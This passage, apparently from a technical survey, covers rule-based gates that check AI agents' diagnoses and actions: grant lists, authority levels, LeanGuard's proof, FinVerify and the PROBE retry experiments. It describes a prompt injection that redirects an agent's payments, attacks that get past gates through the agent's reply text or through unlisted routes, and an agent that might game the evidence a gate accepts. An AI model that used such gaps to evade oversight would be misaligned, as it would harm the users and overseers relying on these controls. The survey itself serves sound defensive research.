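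The labels describe the author's wording, not whether the statement is true. Even when the wording is firm, the agent may not invent details missing from the notebook, such as the time at which to truncate a recording.

Fixed rules enforce these limits, but a language model assigns the labels. In 52% of passages, the best of six combinations of model and prompt got all three labels right: whether the passage contained an instruction, of what type, and how firm it was. The model can therefore label a hedged remark as a FACT, which leaves the check against the signal as the main protection. In tests on 48 recordings, the full system was the only one of seven configurations that avoided both kinds of error. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the recordings came from only three laboratory sessions.

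Rules like these could also apply to a model's diagnosis, narrowing the advice when the diagnosis is hedged. Firm wording is a poor reason to widen the advice, because a model's firm statement may be a guess, whereas a scientist's often reflects something the scientist observed.

### What the agent may change

A grant list contains the actions that a task permits, and the gate refuses everything else. In an example from Handschuh and colleagues, a model has to tell an applicant which documents a master's programme requires. Its prompt lists three actions: looking up the requirements, sending an admission offer and finishing. The grant list includes only the look-up and finishing, so if the model proposes to send an offer, the gate refuses and returns the reason. Although finishing is granted, the task counts as complete only if a look-up has returned evidence.

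Grant lists are easy to audit, but a list that names only actions is coarse. Permission to restart databases covers another team's database unless the list also names which databases the agent may restart. The list also stays the same whether the system is healthy or failing.

Misra and colleagues add three levels of authority, which depend on how the plant uses the model:

- A0, advisory: the model may explain, set priorities, recommend checks and suggest escalation. It may not issue a direct change to the plant as an executable instruction.
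- A1, supervised: the model may propose limited corrections for a person to approve, once the conditions in the operating procedure hold.
- A2, constrained autonomous: the model may propose actions from a predefined set and within fixed operating limits.

The same technically sound correction can therefore pass at A1 and fail at A0. ADMITBench tests this with a distillation column case in which the acceptable response is to escalate and a direct change fails.

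Permissions can also depend on the state of the plant. *OperAItor* distinguishes normal operation, an upset and an emergency. An upset begins when a statistical monitor confirms a fault or an automatic protection engages, and an emergency begins when the plant shuts itself down. In an emergency, the agent may no longer change controllers' target values. The plant's software determines which state applies, so a model cannot gain permissions by describing the situation differently.

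Reducing an agent's powers in an emergency makes sense in a plant where a separate safety system keeps operating. An online shop may have no such system, so the same rule could leave a fault running until an engineer responds.

### Five gates and no trade-offs

ADMIT arranges its checks as gates T0 to T4. The last column of this table gives an invented example of how a proposal to open the blowdown valve could fail at each gate.

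| Gate | What it checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| T0: record integrity | Whether the action record is complete and its references are valid | The record omits a required field |
| T1: evidence | Whether the cited evidence exists, is valid and meets the command's requirements | The record cites only a tank level |
| T2: hazard | Whether the record addresses the relevant danger | The record names a low liquid level instead of high pressure |
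| T3: admissibility | Authority, operating mode, procedure, confidence, reversibility and recovery | The record contains no recovery plan |
| T4: consequences | Whether the predicted effects are acceptable | A simulation shows the column crossing a protective limit |

Fixed rules cannot easily check everything T2 is meant to establish. Misra and colleagues want the record to show enough understanding of the hazard to justify the action. The version of T2 in *OperAItor* checks that the record identifies the hazard and contains the required information, but a model could meet those requirements without understanding the hazard or the information.

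T4 is optional in *OperAItor* and needs a model of the plant. It simulates the next 30 minutes with and without the action, and measures how close each variable comes to its protective limit, using a safety margin that is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. The gate refuses an action if the simulation crosses a limit, or if the smallest margin falls more than 0.2 below what it would be with no action. Because either condition is enough for refusal, an action that would only postpone an unavoidable shutdown can fail, even if the extra minutes would help the operators.

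A pass at one gate cannot offset a failure at another. If an action passes all five, ADMITBench calculates an overall score:

A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

Here s₁ to s₄ measure quality at T1 to T4, and s₅ measures how useful the action is compared with other eligible ones. If any gate fails, the action receives no score. Without this rule, an action with zero for admissibility and full marks elsewhere would score 0.80, even though the agent was not permitted to take it. GSAR's formula allows this kind of compensation, since well-supported claims can offset a bad one and keep the score above the threshold.

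Misra and colleagues score the diagnosis and the action separately, so there are four possible combinations. The names in this table are theirs, and the examples are adapted from PROBE's port fault.

| | Action inadmissible | Action admissible |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis correct** | Hidden action failure: the agent finds the wrong port but changes a service that another team controls | Desired recovery: the agent corrects the port in a service it may change |
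| **Diagnosis wrong or incomplete** | Full failure: the agent blames a network policy and removes it without permission | Safe containment: the agent suspects a policy, lists the policies and asks an engineer |

T2 does not require a complete explanation of the fault, so that it can allow safe containment without one. ADMITBench treats verifying, holding and escalating as proper actions when evidence or authority is lacking. A gate that required a correct diagnosis would block these actions, and it usually could not determine during an incident whether the diagnosis was correct, only whether the action was admissible.

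### Deny, review or allow

VeriWeave reduces all its checks to a single decision. An agent submits a structured request that specifies the operation, the resource, the purpose, the context and the supporting evidence. Let Q be the set of rules that match the request, and let G be 1 if all the required evidence is present and acceptable, and 0 otherwise. The decision D is then:

- D = deny, if any rule in Q forbids the action.
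- D = review, if no rule in Q forbids it but a rule in Q requires review, or G = 0, or Q is empty.
- D = allow, in all other cases.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to deploy software to a production system and attaches an approved change ticket, test results and a rollback plan. No rule forbids the deployment, so the decision is not deny. The documents meet the evidence requirements, so G = 1. But a rule for production changes requires review, so D = review and the request joins a queue for a person to decide. The documents show that the preparations are complete, but not that anyone accountable has accepted the change.

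A prohibition denies any request that would send secret data outside the organization, even if another rule calls for review. A low-risk internal read is allowed if it has a current, signed policy reference and goes to review if it doesn't. An operation that no rule covers also goes to review, so it isn't allowed by default.

The design has a weakness if the agent chooses which evidence to submit. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues argue that removing evidence can never turn another decision into "allow". This is true of a missing change ticket, but it seems not to hold for contradictions. An agent could leave out a failed test report that conflicts with a successful one, and the contradiction check would find nothing. To prevent this, the gate would need to fetch the test reports itself.

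In tests on 60,000 synthetic requests, VeriWeave made the right decision in 98.9% of cases and never wrongly allowed an action. Without its evidence check, it wrongly allowed 28.7% of them. These figures are less impressive than they look because the answer key encodes the same rules about evidence and review that VeriWeave enforces.

In a smaller test of 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian regulations, two people independently decided the correct answers and agreed on every case. VeriWeave matched them in 80% of cases, while Gemma 4 31B, a language model, matched them in 97.3%. Neither system wrongly allowed an action. In all 30 of its errors, VeriWeave sent a request to review that the two people would have allowed, so it delayed more than a third of the 80 acceptable requests. More specific rules might reduce this number.

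### After a refusal

A gate can block the action. In *OperAItor*, this happens after four unsuccessful proposals at one decision point. The plant receives no new command from the agent, while its ordinary controllers and safety systems keep running. Doing nothing is not always safe, though. If a pump has failed and the gate rejects every proposal to start the spare, the spare stays off.

Before finally rejecting a proposal, the gate can return a reason and let the agent try again. ADMIT returns codes for the failed checks and suggests remedies. The gate in *Correct Is Not Governed* returns the exact requirement that the proposal failed to meet, and the replacement has to pass the same rules. Precise reasons seem to help. When Handschuh and colleagues had a model repair faulty rules it had written, the first repair succeeded in 5 of 10 runs with the message "expected ';'" and in all 10 with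 a message that explained how to fix the error.

Those were syntax errors, where the only aim is to satisfy the checker. With a diagnosis, a precise reason for rejection can also show the model how to make a bad action look acceptable. ADMIT lets the agent resubmit with a corrected record, so it may propose the same command again with a better citation. This is fine if the agent had overlooked real evidence, but not if it searched the ledger for any entry that would pass. Limiting attempts reduces the risk, and a reviewer should be able to see the rejected versions.

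Holding a proposal makes more sense when the gate lacks information. In *EPOCH* (2026), a system for automated discovery, each check can pass, fail or remain unresolved. If an infrastructure fault prevents a required check from running, the proposal stays pending. *TRACE* (2026), which controls what an agent may store in its long-term memory, records which evidence a held claim is missing and judges the claim again when matching evidence arrives. *TRACE* sensibly proposes evaluating such holds by how often the requested evidence, once supplied, changes the verdict. If it rarely does, the gate is delaying work for little benefit.

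Software must not treat a missing answer as approval. Handschuh and colleagues found a system that recorded "yes" whenever its model judge was unreachable. In their safer pattern, rules and a model each vote to release, hold or block a payment, the strictest vote wins, and a missing vote counts as a hold. A hackathon team tested this arrangement on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which the agent should not have paid. The agent paid 178 of those 300 with the model alone, 89 with the code checks alone, and none with both. The combination also held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. In an earlier blind test, the agent paid 29 of 600 bad invoices with the combination. Handschuh and colleagues advise against the pattern where the cautious outcome is itself harmful, as when an emergency call is withheld.

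Held proposals often go to a person. VeriWeave sends each one to a queue for the people responsible for that type of action. In another pattern from Handschuh and colleagues, the rules settle the cases they cover, and a person receives the rest along with a model's assessment. The assessment has no formal effect on the outcome, but it may still sway a busy reviewer, so the reviewer should also see the original evidence.

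The gate can also replace the proposed action with a weaker one, as PROBE does when it withholds a correction but still recommends a test. Liu and colleagues specify the replacements in advance. If the agent proposes to discard a recording without enough support, the gate keeps the recording and flags it for review. If the agent proposes to cut a recording short, the gate may instead raise the threshold for detecting events, but only if separate evidence supports that change. Otherwise it flags the recording for review. The extra condition matters because a milder action can still be wrong. For example, an agent without enough evidence to restart a database may also lack grounds to restart one of its copies.

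## What can be proved about a rule-based gate

Most of what engineers can prove about action gates comes from computer security, where the arrangement is much older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The main threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

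- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed the second requirement. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse. Testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson put little trust in such tests as evidence of security, because one team's failure to break in does not show that nobody else can. Likewise, a gate that blocks every bad command in a trial may still let one through later, which is a good reason to want a proof.

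An action gate is a reference monitor for an agent. Fixed rules help it meet the third requirement, that it be small enough to verify, because engineers can read a few hundred lines of rules but cannot completely analyse a large language model. A guidance gate fails the second requirement, that it always be invoked, because the agent can act without it. Engineers could prove which advice a guidance gate lets through, but not what the agent then does, so the guarantees below are about action gates.

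### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor which watches a program's steps, and can halt the program before the next one, can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, a set P of acceptable runs is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. Each violation therefore happens at a definite step, and the monitor has to halt the program before that step.

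"The agent never restarts the orders database without approval" is a safety property, which the agent violates at the step where it makes an unapproved restart. "The fault gets fixed" is not a safety property, because however long the agent has failed, it could still fix the fault at its next step. The monitor therefore never reaches a point where the requirement can no longer be met. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a payment. A monitor can block every action except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop acting.

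Adding a deadline doesn't let a monitor guarantee a repair. "The fault gets fixed within ten minutes" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because time still passes after the agent is halted. A monitor could enforce a deadline of ten agent steps, but only by halting the agent after nine. The agent would then comply with the policy, but the shop would still be down.

Some safety properties are also unenforceable. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, separate the actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A gate can block a restart command, but it can only observe a surge of customers filling the database's memory.

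Schneider's result also shows why a gate can be proved safe and still be useless. Forbidding more runs never violates a safety property, so a gate that forbids everything enforces every safety property it can control. Gates are easy to combine for the same reason. Several gates in sequence enforce all of their policies, so each team can write its own rules without weakening another team's, but the sequence also blocks every action that any one gate blocks by mistake.

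Halting the agent is not always safe. The Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, addresses this problem. A complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify runs the system, and a simpler, trusted controller takes over when safety requires it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that engineers need not prove the backup controller safe in advance if the system runs suitable checks during operation. For an agent, the fallback could be a scripted return to the last working release. However, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure can change a system so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. This is a serious limitation for repair agents, because the system is already broken when they start. Returning to the last release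 would help after a faulty update but not after a disk failure.

### LeanGuard's rule and theorem

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built an action gate with a machine-checked proof. They write its rules in Lean 4, a programming language that can also be used to state theorems and check their proofs. In their main example, a customer wants to exchange an item from an online retailer, but an attacker has planted text in a tool's output telling the agent to bill the price difference to the attacker's gift card. The gate denies the call because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on the customer's account.

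LeanGuard makes each decision from a context c = (a, o, H), where a is the proposed tool call with its arguments, o is a set of facts that trusted software has read from the retailer's systems, and H is the history of earlier events. The agent writes the tool call, but it cannot add claims to o, such as "the customer has already agreed".

A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. If p₁ to pₖ are the permits that apply to the call, r₁ to rₘ the requirements and f₁ to fₙ the prohibitions, the decision D is:

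D(c) = allow ⇔ (p₁(c) ∨ … ∨ pₖ(c)) ∧ (r₁(c) ∧ … ∧ rₘ(c)) ∧ (¬f₁(c) ∧ … ∧ ¬fₙ(c)) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

LeanGuard allows a call exactly when at least one permit covers it, it meets every requirement, it breaks no prohibition, and the software evaluates all of this without an error. It denies every other call, including any that no permit mentions.

The condition about errors covers a case that is easy to overlook. Suppose an order's record is missing, and a rule allows an exchange only if the customer has not already exchanged that order. A carelessly written program would find no earlier exchange and allow the call. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and denies the call, so the gate is fail-closed.

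Rules can also refer to the history of events. They can require that a condition was true at the previous event, was true at some earlier time, or has remained true since a certain event. For example, a rule can require the agent to look up a flight before cancelling it.

The soundness theorem has two parts. First, for every policy and every context c, if LeanGuard returns "allow", then c satisfies the formula above under an independent mathematical definition of what the rules mean. Second, LeanGuard passes a call to the tool only after it has returned "allow". The theorem therefore rules out bugs in which the program evaluates the rules incorrectly, but it doesn't show that the rules themselves are good.

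Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with five open models from the Qwen family. At least 33 calls that the policy forbids took effect without the gate, in 28 of 1,390 runs, and none did with it. They acknowledge that the gate guarantees this result by construction, so its effect on task completion is more informative. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 68.9% with a gate that only refused forbidden calls. When the gate also returned the violated rule and a hint, they completed 70.9%, a difference from the ungated agents that could easily be chance. The gate lowered task completion only slightly here, although the ungated agents had rarely broken the rules.

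### Three conditions for any guarantee

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives a general argument for why a gate can prevent harm. Let L be the set of acceptable histories of effects, including the empty history. If u is the history so far and x is the next effect, the gate releases x only if u followed by x is in L. Each release therefore leads from one acceptable history to another, so by induction no unacceptable history can arise.

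The proof takes only a few lines because its assumptions are strong. The assumptions made by Ferrando and by Sankar and colleagues reduce to three conditions. Every consequential act must pass through a gate that can stop it. The gate's observations must be true at the moment of the act. The written policy must forbid everything it should.

The first condition failed when Sankar and colleagues tested their gate, LeanGuard, on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. LeanGuard checks tool calls, so it misses harm that the agent does through the text of its reply. In customer-service and travel tasks where only the text mattered, attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the gate and 30.2% with it. Across all of DTap, 289 attacks succeeded despite the gate, and it allowed no call that changed anything in any of them. In some, the agent misreported a bill or asked for passport details under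 a pretext. A repair agent could do similar harm by persuading an engineer to run a command that the gate would have refused.

An agent can also act on the system by a route that the rules don't mention. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its writers have found every way to send one, including those buried deep in the system. An agent could restart the orders database with the restart command, but also by killing its process, rebooting the machine or changing a setting that triggers a restart. LeanGuard deals with this by stopping any call whose effect it cannot determine. On DTap, the calls it stopped included 2,728 general shell commands. This rule is sound for a customer-service agent, but it would leave a repair agent that works mostly through a shell able to do very little.

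The second condition failed in the τ²-bench tests. A separate model call simulated the screen on which customers confirm an action, and in some runs it recorded an approval incorrectly, for instance by leaving out the customer's payment limit. The gate then applied correct rules to an incorrect record. A log line planted by an attacker could cause the same kind of error.

A fact can also stop being true between the gate's check and the agent's action. For example, two agents might look after the shop's database and its standby copy. The first asks to restart the database, and the gate confirms that the standby is healthy. Before the restart begins, the second agent takes the standby down for maintenance, which the gate allows because the database is still running. Both checks were correct when made, but the restart then takes the shop offline. Ferrando's proof excludes this case by assuming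 that decisions and effects happen strictly one after another. With several agents, the gate must check and release each action as a single operation that no other action can interrupt.

LeanGuard protects against stale evidence in two ways. It ties each approval to the exact call and to the version of the data the customer saw, and accepts that approval only once. It also records that a call is under way before the tool runs, so if a refund request times out, the agent cannot repeat it while nobody knows whether the first one went through.

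The third condition fails when the policy has a gap. In the telecom tasks, the benchmark's instructions limit the total extra data an agent may add to a customer's line, but the Lean policy had no rule for the total, so each top-up could pass while the sum went over the limit. Schneider's standard example has the same structure. Reading a file and sending a message are each harmless alone, but a program that does both in that order can leak the file.

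Engineers can write rules for such combinations if the gate keeps a history, but only for the combinations they foresee. A seemingly safe rule that lets an agent restart any one of the shop's three web servers could also let it restart all three in the same minute. The proof does not help find these gaps. Sankar and colleagues drafted their 45 rules with the help of a language model and corrected them by hand, and they note that the proofs do not catch errors made at this stage.

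A policy's wording can also make it too strict. Ferrando describes a rule that the agent must never *request* an unapproved action. A single such request breaks the rule permanently, even though the gate blocked the action. A gate that refuses everything while a rule is violated will then refuse every later request, including approved ones. A rule about whether the *current* request is approved avoids this, and the gate can still keep a record of the earlier attempt.

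### When the proof is missing

A gate that can only allow or deny has to treat a claim it cannot check like a claim it has refuted. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, separate the two in a system that checks numerical answers from financial agents. It gives one of three verdicts:

- Accept, if the answer passes every check that applies to it.
- Reject, if a deterministic check establishes a violation.
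- Abstain, if no check establishes a violation but the evidence for a required check is missing.

FinVerify cannot reject an answer because of a model's output. It abstains if a learned component classifies the answer as unsupported by the evidence. As in ADMIT, passing one check cannot make up for failing another, so an answer with correct arithmetic still fails if it relies on a document published after the date in question.

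The same three verdicts would suit a diagnosis. If the diagnosis is that a network policy caused the connection to user-service to fail, the gate can reject it when a complete list of policies shows that none applies. The gate should abstain when nobody has listed the policies.

Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on 357 answers from financial agents. It accepted 21 of the 190 wrong answers, while an LLM judge accepted 120. But it accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers, rejecting 65 and abstaining on 33.

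Only a deterministic check can reject, but false rejections can still occur because language models prepare the inputs to those checks. The models extract the figures, periods and units from the documents. Fixed rules discard any quotation that doesn't occur in the source, but they don't verify that the model has assigned a figure to the right year. A valid deduction from a wrong year can "prove" a violation that doesn't exist. The second of the three conditions applies here too. Guan and colleagues did not analyse the 65 false rejections in detail, so it is unclear how many arose this way.

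FinVerify did much better when it could recompute an answer from independent data. On 600 answers about subtotals in company accounts, it used the figures and formulas that the companies had filed with the US financial regulator. It rejected 94 of the 96 wrong answers, accepted one and abstained on the other. It rejected only 17 correct answers. Repair agents rarely have reference data as good as a filed account, but some claims can be checked almost as reliably. For example, software can compare two port numbers without a model to interpret them.

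### A traceable diagnosis can still be false

A grounding check can establish that a diagnosis is traceable, meaning that the records it cites exist, but often not that it is true.

One financial agent in the data that Guan and colleagues studied had to work out how important a division of Caterpillar, a maker of heavy machinery, was to the company. It calculated the division's share of total company revenue, 19.1%. It should have used the combined revenue of all the reportable divisions as the denominator, which gives 17.5%. The agent had retrieved both totals, and its numbers were real and its arithmetic correct. Guan and colleagues attributed only 2 of the 190 wrong answers mainly to an error in arithmetic, signs or accounting identities, and 32 to a wrong definition, method or interpretation. A single model call assigned these labels and nobody checked them, so the counts are rough, but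 rerunning the calculations would clearly have caught few of the errors.

Ferrando gives a condition that shows when no gate could do better. Let obs(τ) be what the gate can see of a run τ, and let b(τ) be the correct verdict. A gate can always be right only if, for any two possible runs τ and τ′:

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′)

If two runs give the gate the same input but require different verdicts, the gate must get one of them wrong. Ferrando applies this to rules about an agent's actions, but it holds for diagnoses too. In the shop, an expired certificate and a botched configuration change can leave the same timeouts in the telemetry. No set of rules that uses only this telemetry can accept the diagnosis "expired certificate" when it is true and reject it when it is false. An LLM judge limited to the same telemetry may be able to identify the more common cause, but not the one that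 occurred. Either kind of gate can only separate the two cases with another observation, such as the certificate's expiry date.

A gate also can't establish that the cited record influenced the diagnosis. Schneider points out that a monitor sees a single run, while some requirements concern what would have happened in others. Engineers can test whether a log line mattered by changing it and checking whether the model still names the same cause, but a gate can't do this by watching one run.

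Handschuh and colleagues sort the ways a model's reply can fail into six kinds. The examples in this table are invented and use the port fault.

| Failure | What the system should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | State the problem and ask again, up to a limit | The diagnosis has no field for the primary cause |
| Not grounded | Reject the statement and give the reason | The model cites a log line that does not exist |
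| Not allowed | Refuse, and give the model the reason on its next turn | The model proposes to change another team's service |
| Incomplete | Work out what is missing and treat the answer as unknown | The model gives the Service's port but not the container's |
| Failed call | Stop and record the reason | The model does not answer in time |
| Plausible but wrong | Seek grounding, a second reader or a person | The model blames a network policy and cites the real connection error |

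Rules can detect the first five kinds and tell them apart. Handschuh and colleagues write that no check on the reply can detect the sixth, which they list so that nobody mistakes a passed check for protection against it. Grounding is one of their remedies, but it helps only if it brings in new evidence. The diagnosis in the last example already has a genuine citation. A second reader who sees only the same log line may make the same mistake, so listing the network policies would be more useful than a second opinion.

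### When a gate is worth having

Since a gate cannot be right about every diagnosis, whether to use one depends on how often it errs and what the errors cost. Let p be the share of advice that is helpful. The gate passes a fraction a of the helpful advice and a fraction b of the harmful advice. Each piece of helpful advice that gets through brings a benefit B, each harmful piece does harm H, and blocked advice has no effect. The average value of a piece of advice is then:

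- without the gate: pB − (1 − p)H
- with the gate: paB − (1 − p)bH

Subtracting the first from the second shows that the gate pays if

(1 − p)(1 − b)H > p(1 − a)B

The left side is the harm that the gate prevents, and the right side is the benefit that it blocks.

In an invented example, 60% of the advice is helpful, and the gate passes 80% of the helpful advice and 30% of the harmful advice. Harmful advice does twice as much harm as helpful advice does good, so p = 0.6, a = 0.8, b = 0.3, B = 1 and H = 2. Without the gate, the average value is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the agent would be better off with no advice. With the gate, it is 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24. The gate prevents harm worth 0.56 and blocks benefits worth 0.12.

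The same gate lowers the value if the model gives better advice. With p = 0.9 and everything else unchanged, the value is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 without the gate and 0.72 − 0.06 = 0.66 with it. The gate is as accurate as before, but there are fewer harmful recommendations for it to stop and more helpful ones for it to block by mistake. It lowers the value once more than 87.5% of the advice is helpful. A team that installs a gate for one model should therefore measure the gate's effect again when it switches to a better model.

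A gate can pass this test and still leave the advice worse than no advice. If only 30% of the advice is helpful, the gate raises the value from −1.1 to −0.18, but turning the advice off would give 0. Gated advice beats no advice only if paB > (1 − p)bH.

The assumption that blocked advice has no effect is reasonable for a guidance gate, since the agent carries on without the hint. It is less reasonable for an action gate during an outage, when every refused repair prolongs the fault. The balance between B and H also varies widely between tasks. Handschuh and colleagues give the example of a payment desk, where holding a legitimate payment delays it by a day and releasing a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. A strict gate makes sense there even if most payments are legitimate.

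FinVerify's results provide measured values of a and b, if an abstention counts as a block. On the 357 agent answers, FinVerify passed 41% of the correct ones and 11% of the wrong ones (a = 0.41, b = 0.11), while the LLM judge passed 93% and 63% (a = 0.93, b = 0.63). FinVerify is the better gate if a wrong answer does more than about 0.87 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Below that, the more lenient judge is better. The comparison somewhat favours FinVerify, because it had access to company filings that the judge did not have.

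LeanGuard's tests on DTap include a case in which a gate could easily do more harm than good. Sankar and colleagues gave the agent permission to read data but not to change it, so the gate blocked most legitimate changes along with the malicious ones. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. If one request in a hundred is an attack, this gate is worth using only if a successful attack does about 77 times as much harm as a completed task does good. The figure is about 62 without the medical tasks, where the gate even blocked patient registration. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require the agent to change anything, the same permissions cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4% and left success on legitimate tasks at about 75%. The gate is therefore worth using there however small the harm from an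 attack.

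## Experiments on guided retries after a failed run

To measure how much advice helps, researchers usually let an agent retry tasks it has failed, this time with some form of help, and count how many it then solves. Zhao and colleagues tested PROBE this way.

### PROBE's evaluation

The study used 257 failed runs from three benchmarks. SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix a fault in a code repository, supplied 102 of them. EnterpriseOps-Gym, which tests office workflows, supplied 106, and AIOpsLab supplied 49. The agent ran on the model Qwen3.5-Plus and got one more attempt at each task, with the same tools and budget as before. Only the information it received differed:

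- the evaluator's feedback on the failed attempt
- that feedback with a summary of the run as recorded by AgentOps, a monitoring tool for agents
- the same, but with a run recorded by LangSmith, a similar tool
- PROBE's recovery hint

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the summaries and PROBE's diagnoses, so PROBE did not benefit from a stronger model. Both models are well behind today's best, so the comparison between the arms is now more useful than the absolute rates.

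| Benchmark | Failed runs | Feedback only | AgentOps summary | LangSmith summary | PROBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 102 | 2.0% | 12.7% | 14.7% | 28.4% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 106 | 0% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| AIOpsLab | 49 | 8.2% | 10.2% | 16.3% | 30.6% |
| All | 257 | 2.33% | 9.34% | 9.34% | 21.79% |

With PROBE's hint, the agent solved 56 of the 257 tasks. The paper's total for LangSmith, the better of the two summaries, corresponds to 24 tasks, but its rates for the three benchmarks imply 26, or 10.1%. On either figure, PROBE led to more than twice as many recoveries as LangSmith.

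PROBE's diagnoses matched those of the human reviewers in 65.37% of cases, compared with 21.79% for the LangSmith summaries and 14.79% for the AgentOps ones. A match only requires the same broad category of failure, and the reviewers used six categories. A program that always answered "insufficient validation", the largest category, would have scored 32.3%, more than either set of summaries. PROBE's lead over that program is 33 percentage points, compared with 44 over the LangSmith summaries.

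Producing a hint took a median of 210 seconds, or 130 seconds on AIOpsLab. This delay matters little when an agent is repairing code overnight, but it matters more when a shop cannot take orders.

### The gap between diagnosis and recovery

A correct diagnosis often failed to produce a repair. The reviewers' categories show where this happened.

| Type of failure | Cases | Diagnosis matched | Recovered |
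|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient validation | 83 | 81 (97.59%) | 21 (25.30%) |
| Handling of tool failures | 47 | 20 (42.55%) | 3 (6.38%) |
| Wrong state or workflow | 42 | 35 (83.33%) | 6 (14.29%) |
| Patch or submission | 35 | 12 (34.29%) | 15 (42.86%) |
| Repeated attempts without progress | 26 | 6 (23.08%) | 5 (19.23%) |
| Runtime or environment | 24 | 14 (58.33%) | 6 (25.00%) |

PROBE recognised nearly all the validation failures, but at least 60 of the correctly diagnosed ones remained unsolved. This is likely because the diagnosis "you did not check" is accurate but doesn't identify what was wrong with the work. An agent that follows the advice runs the test and learns that its patch fails, but still has to write a better one.

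By contrast, PROBE diagnosed 12 of the submission failures correctly and the agent recovered 15, so at least three recoveries happened without a correct diagnosis. Advice to finish the work before submitting can help even if the stated cause is wrong. PROBE's formatter can also give such advice after the gate has refused a diagnosis, so some of these recoveries may have followed refusals. Zhao and colleagues call accurate diagnosis "necessary but not sufficient" for recovery, but the results in their own table contradict the claim that it is necessary.

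Across all six categories, at most 53 recoveries followed a correct diagnosis. PROBE made 168 correct diagnoses, so at least 115 did not lead to a solution.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, measured the gap more directly using ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it in a container. An agent without help completed 39.6% of 134 tasks. When it received the diagnosis as a label, with no repair attached, it completed 38.8%. The success rate rose to 90.3% when a fixed rule also ranked the available actions by how well they suited the goal and the current stage of the task, and hid all but the top 12.

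Wang and colleagues then tested the instructions and the ranked list of allowed actions separately. The instructions alone lowered success by 0.75 points and the list alone raised it by 3.7, but together they raised it by 49.3. The instructions only worked when the list matched them, which suggests that a guidance gate and an action gate designed together could achieve much more than either alone. However, they wrote the ranking rule for a small world with known objects and a short list of valid actions, which a repair agent with shell access doesn't have.

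### What the PROBE comparison leaves out

PROBE differs from the summaries in how it selects evidence, the form of its diagnosis, its gate and the format of its hint. Zhao and colleagues changed all four at once. They didn't test PROBE without the gate, and they don't report how often the gate refused a diagnosis. The 21.79% is therefore a result for the whole pipeline, and the gate could have produced most of the improvement or none of it, or even made the result slightly worse.

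The AIOpsLab results are the best hint that the form of the guidance matters. PROBE's diagnoses and the LangSmith summaries each matched the reviewers' diagnoses in 44.9% of cases, but PROBE led to 15 recoveries and LangSmith to 8. PROBE's four-part instructions may have been easier to carry out. But the seven-case difference could be chance, and two diagnoses in the same broad category need not be equally good. Even if the instructions helped, the benefit may have come from how the gate writes advice rather than from what it rejects.

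The study also could not measure harm from advice that passed the gate. Every task had already failed, so a retry could not lower the score. Misleading advice and useless advice both count as "not recovered", even if the misleading advice made the agent damage a second service.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, show how much harm intervention can do when some runs would have succeeded anyway. They trained a small model to predict, during a run, whether the agent would fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the last action or added a warning. The predictor scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet on a question-answering benchmark, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the type of intervention. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost at most four points.

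Let p be the share of tasks that the agent would fail without help, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. Intervention raises the success rate if

p > d / (r + d)

In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the threshold was about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the tasks on its own, which is above the threshold, and intervention helped as predicted, by up to 4.7 points. In PROBE's evaluation, p is 1 because every task had already failed, so the inequality holds if the advice rescues at least one task. A deployed agent often has no evaluator to detect that a run has failed. If it asks for advice whenever it suspects a failure, p falls below 1, and the tasks ruined by the advice must be weighed against those it rescues.

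Vasudev and colleagues also replaced the standard warning with an explanation that the agent's own model wrote for the specific case. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell to 24.7%. More specific advice is not necessarily safer, which is a reason to measure what a gate lets through.

### AgentTether: corrections during the retry

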